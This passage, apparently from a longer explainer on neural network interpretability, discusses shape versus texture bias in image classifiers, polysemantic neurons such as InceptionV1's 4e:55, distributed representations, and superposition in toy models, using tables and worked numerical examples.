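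A network whose answers favor texture can still have shape features in its hidden layers. It can detect curves but give them little weight when they conflict with a texture such as fur. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the bias depends on training. When they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in random styles, which makes texture useless for identifying the category, its shape bias rose to about 81 percent.

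### Was it texture?

The conflict test has problems. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the repainted pictures carry texture over the background as well as the object, so a network has more texture than shape to use. The "texture" often includes outlines and parts of the object it was taken from. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows more pictures in which the texture cue contains shape information.

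The formula also leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose a network is shown 1,000 such pictures and gives 110 shape answers and 390 texture answers. Its shape bias is 110/500, or 22 percent. A network that gives 11 shape answers and 39 texture answers on the same pictures has the same bias, although its answers matched neither cue on the other 950.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disturbed the overall shape by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid of tiles and shuffling the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and they removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, seeing each image for a fifth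 of a second. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
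| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape. The large drop for the 6 by 6 shuffle supports this, but the comparison with texture is uneven. By their measurements, the smoothing filter leaves about 52 percent of the texture in an image, while the shuffle leaves only about 18 percent of the shape. The shuffle also adds seams that no training photograph has. So the experiment is good evidence that local shape matters a great deal to these networks, but weaker evidence that texture matters less.

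The result also qualifies BagNet's. BagNet's patches are about the same size as the tiles in the 6 by 6 shuffle, yet the ordinary ResNet-50 loses almost three quarters of its accuracy when those tiles are shuffled. Small patches hold enough information to classify most photographs, but the ordinary network apparently depends on structure that extends across patches, unless the seams created by shuffling cause the whole loss.

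Shuffling the larger tiles makes little difference to people or to most of the networks. The test measures which information a viewer can do without, and a dog's head on one tile is often enough to identify the dog. So a viewer who recognizes the shuffled images may still see whole shapes, as people do.

### Vision transformers and training without labels

The last four networks in the table are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets distant patches exchange information from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional network begins with small windows. The original design, ViT, has almost the same results as ResNet-50 with modern training, even though its early access to the whole image might seem to favour whole shapes. CLIP, trained to match images with their captions, comes closest to people. Training therefore seems to matter at least as much as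 architecture, though EfficientNet still depends heavily on local shape despite a modern training recipe. Burgert and colleagues also warn that some pretrained networks may have an advantage because their training included altered images similar to the shuffled ones.

These scores measure what transformers rely on in an image, not what their layers contain, so they don't settle whether a transformer builds objects out of edges. They also come from everyday photographs. Networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on aerial and satellite images depended much more on texture, which makes sense for categories such as fields and residential areas.

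Other recent work changes the training to encourage the use of shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compares networks trained with and without a schedule modelled on the development of human vision, using three photograph collections. The schedule increased reliance on shape, but the paper measures this with the same conflict pictures and formula, so the criticisms above apply to the size of the increase.

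Networks can learn a progression from simple to complex features without labels. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, built an eleven-layer network in which each layer learns only to keep the combinations of its inputs that vary most across photographs. After 10,000 images, the early layers responded to edges and colours, and the later ones to textures, shapes and objects. To test whether the last layer's features meant something to people, the researchers showed participants 24 images that strongly activated a neuron, or 24 with the opposite response, and asked which of two further groups matched. Participants were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the same network before training and 96 percent for an ordinary network trained on ImageNet with labels.

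Edge detection is expected in this network because every layer begins with fixed edge filters. The later features are more informative. Accuracy fell to 60 percent when only the last layer learned and the others stayed random, so learning in the earlier layers matters. But the test used only the images with the most extreme activations, and the 68 percent for an untrained network shows that people can find a common theme in such images even when the network has learned nothing.

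### How the four claims do

| Claim | For these networks | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each neuron stands for one nameable thing | Partly supported | Some neurons pass demanding tests, but others have unrelated triggers |
| 2. Features grow more complex with depth | Supported | Edges, curves and heads appear in that order, alongside textures and colours |
| 3. The weights build later features from earlier ones | Partly supported | The evidence is strong for curves and thinner for a few later circuits |
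| 4. Training finds this arrangement unaided | Partly supported | Nobody supplies the features, but the design supplies small windows and shared weights |

The ratings apply to convolutional networks trained on photographs, especially InceptionV1. The experiments described here don't settle claims 1 to 3 for vision transformers. Even claim 4 has exceptions among image networks, since Olah mentions in his slides that some networks trained to play Atari games seem mostly not to learn features with a clear meaning.

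Much of the support for claims 1 and 3 comes from neurons that researchers chose because they looked promising, and the most thorough study covers ten of them. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80 percent of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons, the team understood about 850 neurons there and about 2,150 of the remaining 9,000, or 24 percent. Those remaining neurons are in the later layers, where the layered picture places parts and whole objects.

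## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

A neuron in the tenth layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call it 4e:55, for unit 55 in layer mixed4e. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic, and they are the most direct evidence against claim 1, that each neuron stands for one nameable thing.

### A definition and some hard cases

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to two or more kinds of input, each on its own, and no single property shared by those inputs explains the responses. Olah and colleagues define the term similarly and call a feature that responds to only one thing "pure". The shared property may concern how the inputs look or what they mean, and it need not have a name, but it must predict the neuron's activation on new inputs. A list such as "cat or car" does not count as one property. No mathematical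 rule distinguishes a property from a list, so the definition always involves some judgement.

It can be hard to tell whether the things a neuron responds to are unrelated. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas's program described one neuron as a detector for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but all three have vertical rails, a property that was not labelled in their images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a feature in the image network ResNet-50 that helps to identify both mops and the Komondor, a dog whose coat looks like a mop. A shared property is harder to find in other cases. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats some examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet-50 in 2024, including a neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars.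 The appendix to *Feature Visualization* adds two borderline cases from InceptionV1.

| What activates the neuron | Possible shared property | Polysemantic? |
|---|---|---|
| Cradles, buses, fire escapes | Vertical rails | No |
| Mops, Komondor dogs | Thick hanging strands | No |
| Satellite dishes, sombreros | A similar outline | Probably not |
| Turtle shells, fretted instruments | Perhaps a grid of lines | Unclear |
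| Clock faces, combination locks, tall birds | A dial, but not for the birds | Probably |
| Lipstick, wild boars | None that is apparent | Yes |

### Why 4e:55 has no hidden common property

Neuron 4e:55 responds to cats, foxes and cars. *Feature Visualization* (2017) tested it by generating several images at once, optimizing each one to activate the neuron and to look different from the others. The resulting images showed all three subjects, which suggests that the neuron doesn't simply detect a pair of round, shiny things, even though headlights look a little like eyes.

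The same test can also show that a neuron responds to a single property. For a neuron in the sixth layer, the first generated image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the penalty for similarity, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur. Photographs confirmed this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. For a neuron in the eleventh layer, the generated images showed several kinds of ball that look different from one another.

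Generated images show what causes the activation, but the penalty can also force irrelevant details into them. Photographs from the dataset avoid this problem but don't show which part of the scene matters. For 4e:55, the two kinds of evidence agree. Olah and colleagues report that the neuron responds to a cat's eyes and whiskers, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". The legs are especially hard to explain with the headlight theory, since they have nothing like a pair of eyes.

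InceptionV1 has a clean car detector two layers before 4e:55, so it had already separated cars from animals before mixing them. This is further evidence that 4e:55 responds to unrelated things. It could still be detecting a shared property that no person would recognize, but that property would have to be present in cat legs and car fronts and absent from most other things.

### Views, varieties and concepts without a name

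A neuron can respond to very different inputs without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, then combines them in a neuron that responds to both. This is invariance, because the neuron responds to one kind of object whichever way it faces. Invariance and polysemanticity differ in whether the detected things are related. The wiring alone doesn't show this, since a neuron for cats and cars could also add up the outputs of two separate detectors.

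Many categories also contain things that look nothing alike. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied a close variant of AlexNet. For each category, they sorted about 1,300 training images into ten groups that the network represented similarly, averaged the 15 most typical images in each group, and used each average as the starting point for a generated image. The images generated for the "grocery store" output neuron included rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront. Those for "movie theater" included rows of seats and the outside of the building. These neurons are multifaceted, but the things each one responds to belong to a single concept. The researchers chose the number of groups, so the method cannot show how many facets a neuron has.

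Nguyen and colleagues saw no clear variety in the images for a single neuron in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the images differed more and more, at first in angle and colour and later in the kind of object. In the two hidden layers near the output, which are fully connected with 4,096 neurons each, some neurons seemed to mix quite different concepts. One generated image combined a turtle with a scuba diver. The photographs that activated this neuron most also included whales and sharks, so it might detect "something underwater". Pictures of empty blue water and of a turtle on a beach would help test this. If the neuron responded to the water but not to the turtle, "underwater" would describe it better than a list of animals. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether such neurons truly mixed concepts or their groups of images were impure, even after trying two other visualization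 methods.

The vertical-rails neuron shows that a neuron can be confusing simply because the researcher has no word for the concept it detects. The high-low frequency detectors were also puzzling until someone thought of comparing fine detail with smoothness. A feature that tracks entropy would look polysemantic to someone who had never studied thermodynamics, because it increases both when a gas gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. Some neurons that now seem polysemantic may likewise track a single property. This is less plausible for a neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars, but failing to find a common property does not prove that there is none.

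### Twenty-five links behind one weight

Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for reading circuits. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 5 × 5 = 25 possible links. A path through three such neurons has 125 possible combinations of meanings.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 for either a cat face or a car front, and a weight of +2 connects it to a later neuron that detects vehicles. Either image then adds 2 to the vehicle neuron's sum. Another neuron, with an activation of 1 for cats and 0 for cars, can cancel the cat's contribution through a weight of −2. Someone who read only the first weight would wrongly conclude that the network treats cats as evidence for vehicles.

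Experiments that test claim 3 by switching neurons off have the same difficulty. Switching off neuron 4e:55 removes information about both cats and cars, so any effect could come from losing either.

### How common they are

In InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons become more common towards the output. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts most of the first 1,056 neurons into families such as lines, curves and textures, but some fifth-layer neurons respond to too many things to describe simply. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* reports neurons with several unrelated triggers from the ninth layer on. By the twelfth, most of the generated images are "nonsensical collages". The researchers made these judgements by eye, and spent only a few minutes on many of the early-layer neurons.

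Mu and Andreas counted the neurons that respond to unrelated things in a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained to recognize scenes. For each neuron in the last convolutional layer, they marked the image areas with the top 0.5 percent of its activations. A program then searched for the combination of up to ten labels, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that best matched those areas. They inspected 128 of the 512 neurons by hand and judged 31 percent polysemantic. Another 28 neurons, or 22 percent, had unrelated words in their descriptions but responded to a common visual property, so the labels alone would have given a higher figure. Even the ten-label descriptions fitted poorly. On average, the overlap between the description and the activation was only 10 percent of the total area they covered together.

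The count also depends on which activations researchers examine. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a description of each range. One neuron matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. About 85 percent of neurons were polysemantic when they counted a neuron as having a single meaning only if the descriptions of all five ranges were related. Looking only at the strongest activations can therefore make a neuron seem much more specialized than it is.

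But probably fewer than 85 percent of neurons have several real meanings. In the weakest activation range, 93 percent of neurons received vague descriptions such as "black or blue or grey", and the same program gave such descriptions to untrained networks. Weak activations may often be noise. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that their judgements are subjective, though they found that the network uses several of the ranges when it classifies an image.

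Automatic scores make it possible to compare many networks. The SemanticLens study splits the images that activate a neuron into two groups and has another network turn each image into a list of numbers that reflects its content. If v₁ and v₂ are the sums of these lists for the two groups, the score is

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(v₁, v₂)

where cos is the cosine similarity, so the score is 0 when the two groups have the same overall content. The study's interpretability scores correlated at more than 0.74 with the judgements of human participants. Among networks trained on ImageNet, the narrow ResNet-18 had more polysemantic neurons than wider networks of the same type. Neurons in vision transformers were harder to interpret than those in ResNets, and longer training made neurons clearer. However, the score measures how different the groups are, so a many-sided neuron can also score high.

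Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, found higher polysemanticity scores in the last stage of ResNet-50 than in the stage before. This agrees with the observations on InceptionV1, but it is weak evidence. The score also rises when the groups of images match dataset categories and are easy to name. Both are more likely for features near the output, so the score could increase with depth even if unrelated triggers became no more common. The score is also based only on each neuron's 50 strongest responses.

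Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *NeuronScope* (2026) examines a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B whose triggers form several separate groups, which a single description would hide. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, but only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7 percent, accounted for more than half the variation in a neuron's activation. Polysemantic neurons may be one reason, but an explanation can also be poor because the neuron has no clear pattern or because GPT-4 missed it. Researchers at the company Goodfire argued in 2026 that single neurons are interpretable after all.

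Some measurements of polysemanticity in language models are easy to misread. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the 30 percent of GPT-2's neurons that were most active for each of two classes of film review and found an overlap of more than 60 percent. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 30 percent, and a neuron that responds to ordinary words about films would be active for both classes without being polysemantic.

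Words with two meanings can also make a neuron look polysemantic. A neuron that is active for "bank" in sentences about lenders and about rivers may just detect the written word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested 407 such words in nine language models. Sentences that shared a word but not its meaning activated more similar sets of neurons than sentences that shared a meaning but not the word. Correcting for this in GPT-2 removed 6.5 percent of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one layer and 10.4 percent on average across layers. They consider this a conservative estimate, but it leaves most of the flagged neurons unexplained.

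### Why polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features. But at least three other arrangements would also produce polysemantic neurons.

A network may have no more features than neurons, but the features may lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose two features, cat and car, are each either 0 or 1. One neuron computes cat + car, and another computes cat − car, with ReLU replacing negative results by 0. If cat and car never appear together, a later layer can recover cat from the second neuron and car from the first minus the second.

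| In the image | First neuron | Second neuron | Cat, as read | Car, as read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first neuron responds to both cats and cars, although each could have its own neuron. Because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, training somewhat favors giving each feature its own neuron, which would avoid the error in the last row. But if cats and cars appear independently, each in 1 percent of images, they appear together in only one image in 10,000. Training then does little to correct the error, and the random starting weights may determine whether the two features share a neuron. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* cites a finding by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) that starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when a network has enough capacity.

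Some calculations also require mixing. A network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², and a neuron that tracks x + y is active when either number is large. One could argue that x + y is the real feature in this case. Either way, it is hard to think of a calculation that would require a neuron to combine signals for lipstick and wild boars.

A network could also use the size of an activation to carry meaning, in which case its features would not simply be directions. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 for cats and 3 for cars. Subtracting 2 and applying ReLU gives 0 for cats and 1 for cars, so a later layer can tell them apart. La Rosa and colleagues' neuron for windmills, closets and amusement parks would fit this pattern if its weaker responses are more than noise. In InceptionV1, multiplying a layer's activations by a constant can change what later layers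 represent, which also suggests that size matters. But researchers can often detect or change a concept in a network using a single direction, so much of the information seems to be linear.

The third possibility is a code in which no part stands for a feature. Nielsen's four-output digit network would work like this if its outputs gave the answer in binary. The neuron for the last binary digit would be active for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which have no shape in common. Calling every combination of active neurons a feature would explain very little, because n on-off neurons have 2ⁿ combinations. Mathematicians use such codes to prove what networks can compute, often with weights too extreme for ordinary training to produce. A network that had to memorize a large amount of patternless data might still learn a similar code.

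These differences affect how the features can be recovered. If a layer has no more features than neurons and the features lie at right angles, rotating the layer's axes can give each feature its own axis. With superposition, no rotation can do this, because there are more features than axes. The clean car detector before 4e:55 shows that InceptionV1 can separate cars from animals, but it doesn't show how many features the later layers hold. Superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of polysemantic neurons, but establishing this requires evidence of how many features there are and how they are arranged, which a list of one neuron's triggers cannot provide.

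## Concepts spread over many neurons, and superposition

A network can represent cats as a pattern of activity over several neurons, even if no single neuron is reserved for cats. Claim 1, that each neuron stands for one nameable thing, rules out such patterns. Researchers who used networks to model the mind had described them in detail by the mid-1980s, long before deep learning.

### One neuron per concept, or a pattern over many

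A local code has one neuron for each thing it represents. The best-known example is the "grandmother cell", which comes from a joke Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In it, a surgeon cured a patient's obsession with his mother by removing every brain cell that responded to her, then went on to study grandmother cells. Textbooks adopted the name for a position that few people wanted to defend. In 2005, researchers recording from patients with epilepsy found a neuron that looked like a real grandmother cell because it was active for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with Aniston in *Friends*.

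In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) argued for the alternative to local codes, in which each concept is a pattern over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. They thought many people assumed local codes simply because such codes are easy to understand, and they gave several reasons to prefer distributed ones. The chapter appeared in Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), a two-volume work on networks as models of thought.

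Distributed codes help a network generalize. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, then learning that chimpanzees like onions changes weights that the gorilla pattern also uses, so the network will predict that gorillas like onions too. If each animal had its own neuron, the gorilla neuron's weights wouldn't change. Distributed codes also make new concepts easier to add. In a network of a million neurons, each with random connections to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one neuron is already connected to all six neurons in a particular set is about one in a million. A distributed code doesn't need such a neuron because it can represent the new concept as a new pattern over the existing ones.

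Spreading concepts over many neurons also makes the effects of damage milder. In one simulation, a network with 20 intermediate neurons learned arbitrary meanings for 20 words. Removing one of those neurons usually caused a few more errors on several words instead of wiping out one word. In 10,000 tests with a neuron missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it gave the exact meaning of another word.

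Hinton and colleagues also worked out when such a code can represent more words than it has neurons. Suppose each intermediate neuron is active for a whole set of w words, such as all four-letter words with a certain beginning, and each word activates u of these neurons. An active neuron sends input to every property of every word in its set, and a property counts as present only if all u neurons support it. The word's own properties always pass. If each property belongs to a fraction p of all words, the chance that a wrong one also passes is

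f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

With w = 200 and u = 100, there are twice as many words as neurons. If each property belongs to 1 percent of words, f is about 5 in 10 million, but if each belongs to 10 percent, wrong properties almost always pass. The code can hold more words than neurons only because the properties are rare, a condition that also appears in the modern theory of superposition.

Smolensky (1988), in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, disagreed with claim 1 more bluntly, labeling the idea that single units have the meanings of words "to be rejected". He proposed instead that concepts are patterns over many units, a view he had already developed in a chapter for the 1986 collection. He argued that because units interact in simple ways, a network whose units stood for whole concepts could not manage tasks as complex as answering questions.

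These were arguments about how a mind might work, supported by small simulations. Smolensky thought a serious test was at least a decade away. These arguments show that claim 1 was never the only option, but not that trained image networks use the alternative.

### Features as directions

A layer's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point, with one axis for each neuron. In this picture, a feature is a direction. Each feature i has a list of numbers Wᵢ, one per neuron, and when features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the layer's activations are

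h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

A feature with its own neuron is the special case in which Wᵢ has a single nonzero entry. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of all its inputs, so it can read a feature along any direction just as easily.

Two neurons are enough to show what this means for claim 1. Suppose s is 1 when an image has stripes, and r is 1 when it is red. Instead of giving each feature a neuron, the layer computes

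neuron 1 = 0.8s − 0.6r
neuron 2 = 0.6s + 0.8r

This rotates the two feature directions by about 37 degrees and keeps them at right angles. The next layer recovers stripes as 0.8 × neuron 1 + 0.6 × neuron 2, and red as −0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2.

| In the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Stripes, as read | Red, as read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes only | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Red only | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
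| Both | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

No information is lost, even when both features are present, but neither neuron represents a single feature. Neuron 2, for example, responds to stripes and also to red things.

The neurons in this example have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative. In such a layer, features have no particular reason to line up with individual neurons, because you could rotate all the activations, reverse the rotation in the next layer's weights, and get identical outputs. The same is true of the lists of numbers that language models use for words. With a ReLU, such a rotation would generally change the outputs. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, though they don't always.

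At most m directions can be at right angles to one another in a layer of m neurons. If small overlaps are acceptable, many more will fit, and their number grows exponentially with m. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the sum of the products of their entries, which is also the cosine of the angle between them. A classic result that Ivanitskiy and colleagues use, the Welch–Rankin bound, says how small the largest overlap can be when n features share m neurons:

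largest overlap ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For 10,000 features in 100 neurons, this is about 0.1. So even in the best arrangement, some pairs of features interfere, each adding about a tenth of its strength to the other's reading.

### A network that has to store too many features

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons, along directions that overlap. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea to studies of embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn superposition on their own.

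Their network receives a list x of n made-up features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, where m is less than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. Entry (i, j) of WᵀW measures how much the directions of features i and j overlap, and therefore how much feature j affects the reading of feature i. Training adjusts W and the biases b to reduce the loss, which is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features. The importance Iᵢ sets how heavily an error on feature i counts. For example, a floppy-ear feature matters more than most to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

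One experiment used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, with each feature 30 percent less important than the one before. When all the features were always active, the network gave the five most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, and when features were rare enough, even the most important ones did. A version without the ReLU stored only the top five, no matter how rare the features were. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the basic results.

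The ReLU can make storing extra features useful because it turns negative readings into 0. Feature j causes no error if it pushes the reading of an absent feature i below zero. A slightly negative bias can also cancel small positive leaks. Without the ReLU, both positive and negative leaks add to the loss, and storing an extra feature never lowers it.

### When packing beats dropping

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. The network can drop the second feature by setting W = [1, 0] and always outputting that feature's average. Or it can store both features in the one dimension with W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂, and read the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are exact if only one feature is active, but if both are active, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.3, for example, h is 0.5 and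 the readings are 0.5 and 0.

Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. For equally important features, dropping gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4, and packing with biases of 0 gives p²/3.

| Probability that a feature is active | Loss when dropping one | Loss when packing both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

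Packing fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability p², while dropping a feature fails whenever that feature is active, which happens with probability p. The two losses are equal at p = 4/7, or about 0.57. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, the error that packing adds to the first feature matters more by comparison, and packing has the lower loss only below p = 0.16.

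Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of rarity and importance, and found a similar sharp boundary between dropping and packing. They call it a phase change because the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other where the loss curves cross. In a later comment, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly. He found a third arrangement, in which the network merges two frequent, important features into one, and found that one of the transitions is gradual. In another comment, Redwood's researchers reported that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions.

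### Five features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues found that a network with two hidden dimensions stores only two of five features when all five are always active. When each feature is inactive 80 percent of the time, the network stores four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stores all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

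The five features, A to E, have directions of length 1 at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and features that aren't neighbours overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. Every bias is −0.31, just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours.

If only A is active, with a strength of 1, its reading is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The readings for B and E are 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and those for C and D are −0.81 − 0.31 = −1.12, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output therefore shows only A, at a little less than its true strength.

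When A and C are both active, A's reading is 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, and so is C's, so both become 0. B lies between them and receives a leak from each, so its reading is 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. The network therefore misses both active features and reports B, which is inactive.

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
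| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A better readout couldn't fix this. The directions of A and C add up to 0.62 times the direction of B, so the two hidden numbers are the same whether A and C are both fully active or B alone is active at a strength of 0.62. The readout can only guess the more likely case. If the features are active independently with probability p, having exactly one active feature is (1 − p)/p times as likely as having exactly two that are non-neighbours. This ratio is 99 to 1 when p is 0.01, so guessing a single feature is nearly always right, but the two cases are equally likely when p is 0.5.

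The bias also removes any lone feature with a strength below 0.31. Trained networks partly compensate for the bias by using directions longer than 1. The pentagon needs a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45 to return exactly 1 for a lone, fully active feature. But the longer directions also raise the false reading of B to 0.45 before the bias is applied.

Concepts are less likely to be confused when their directions are packed less tightly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each mixture of one or two of these colours has its own point. Different colours share a point only if all three can mix, in which case a dark red lands on the same point as a medium salmon.

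Which features occur together also matters. In the pentagon, the neighbours A and B can both be recovered when they are active at the same time, but A and C cannot. When Elhage and colleagues made some features always appear together, the trained networks put them at right angles when possible and side by side otherwise. Features that never appeared together pointed in opposite directions, where they can't interfere with each other.

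The pentagon also depends on the features being similarly common. If all five are equally important and four are active 5 percent of the time, but the fifth is about 2.5 times rarer, the best arrangement drops the fifth and places the other four in two opposite pairs. In larger networks, features formed triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes, though Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is partly specific to their toy model.

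### How the neurons become polysemantic

The pentagon's two hidden neurons respond to the five features as follows:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

Both neurons are polysemantic. If B were cat faces and C were car fronts, both would activate neuron 2, much as they activate InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55. Rotating the pentagon would change the numbers, but both neurons would still be polysemantic. No two of the five directions lie on the same line, so each neuron can be at right angles to at most one of them and must respond to at least four.

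These neurons have no activation function, however, so nothing in training pushed features to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues ran a fairer test by putting a ReLU on the hidden layer as well, using ten features and five neurons. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

| How often each feature is active | Best network found |
|---|---|
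| 50 percent or more | Every stored feature has its own neuron |
| 20 to 50 percent | Three features have their own neurons, and three more share two neurons |
| 5 to 8 percent | Eight features share five neurons, all of them polysemantic |
| 4 percent or less | Each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons |

Five neurons form ten pairs, so the last arrangement fits ten features without using any pair twice. The table shows the best solutions, but an ordinary training run may stop at a worse one.

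In this experiment the network only had to copy its input, and the hidden ReLU hindered it. Elhage and colleagues therefore gave another network a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 neurons. The direct method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons cover only 20 features. When features were always active, every neuron served a single feature. When each feature was active with probability 0.1, a few neurons were slightly mixed, and at 0.001 all the neurons were highly polysemantic. Networks can therefore compute with features in superposition as well as store them, at least for this simple function.

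At intermediate sparsity levels, many neurons had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Their strongest activations would nearly all come from the main feature, and their weaker ones from a mixture of features. La Rosa and colleagues' results for a real image network fit this pattern.

### Distributed, polysemantic, rotated and superposed

"Distributed", "polysemantic", "rotated" and "superposed" describe different properties, each of which can occur without some of the others, though researchers often use the words interchangeably. A concept is distributed if it is stored as a pattern over several neurons that also serve other concepts. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. A code is rotated if its feature directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons, so that turning the axes would give each feature its own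 neuron. A code is superposed if it has more features than neurons, so the feature directions have to overlap.

| Code | Distributed | Polysemantic | Rotated | Superposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each feature | No | No | No | No |
| Coloured shapes, with four colour neurons and four shape neurons | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stripes and red, turned by 37 degrees | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
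| Two features with opposite signs on one neuron | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The pentagon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Elhage and colleagues adapt the coloured-shapes example from neuroscience. A red triangle is a pattern over two neurons. The "red" neuron is part of the patterns for four different items, but it still has one clear meaning. So a distributed code can consist entirely of neurons with clear meanings.

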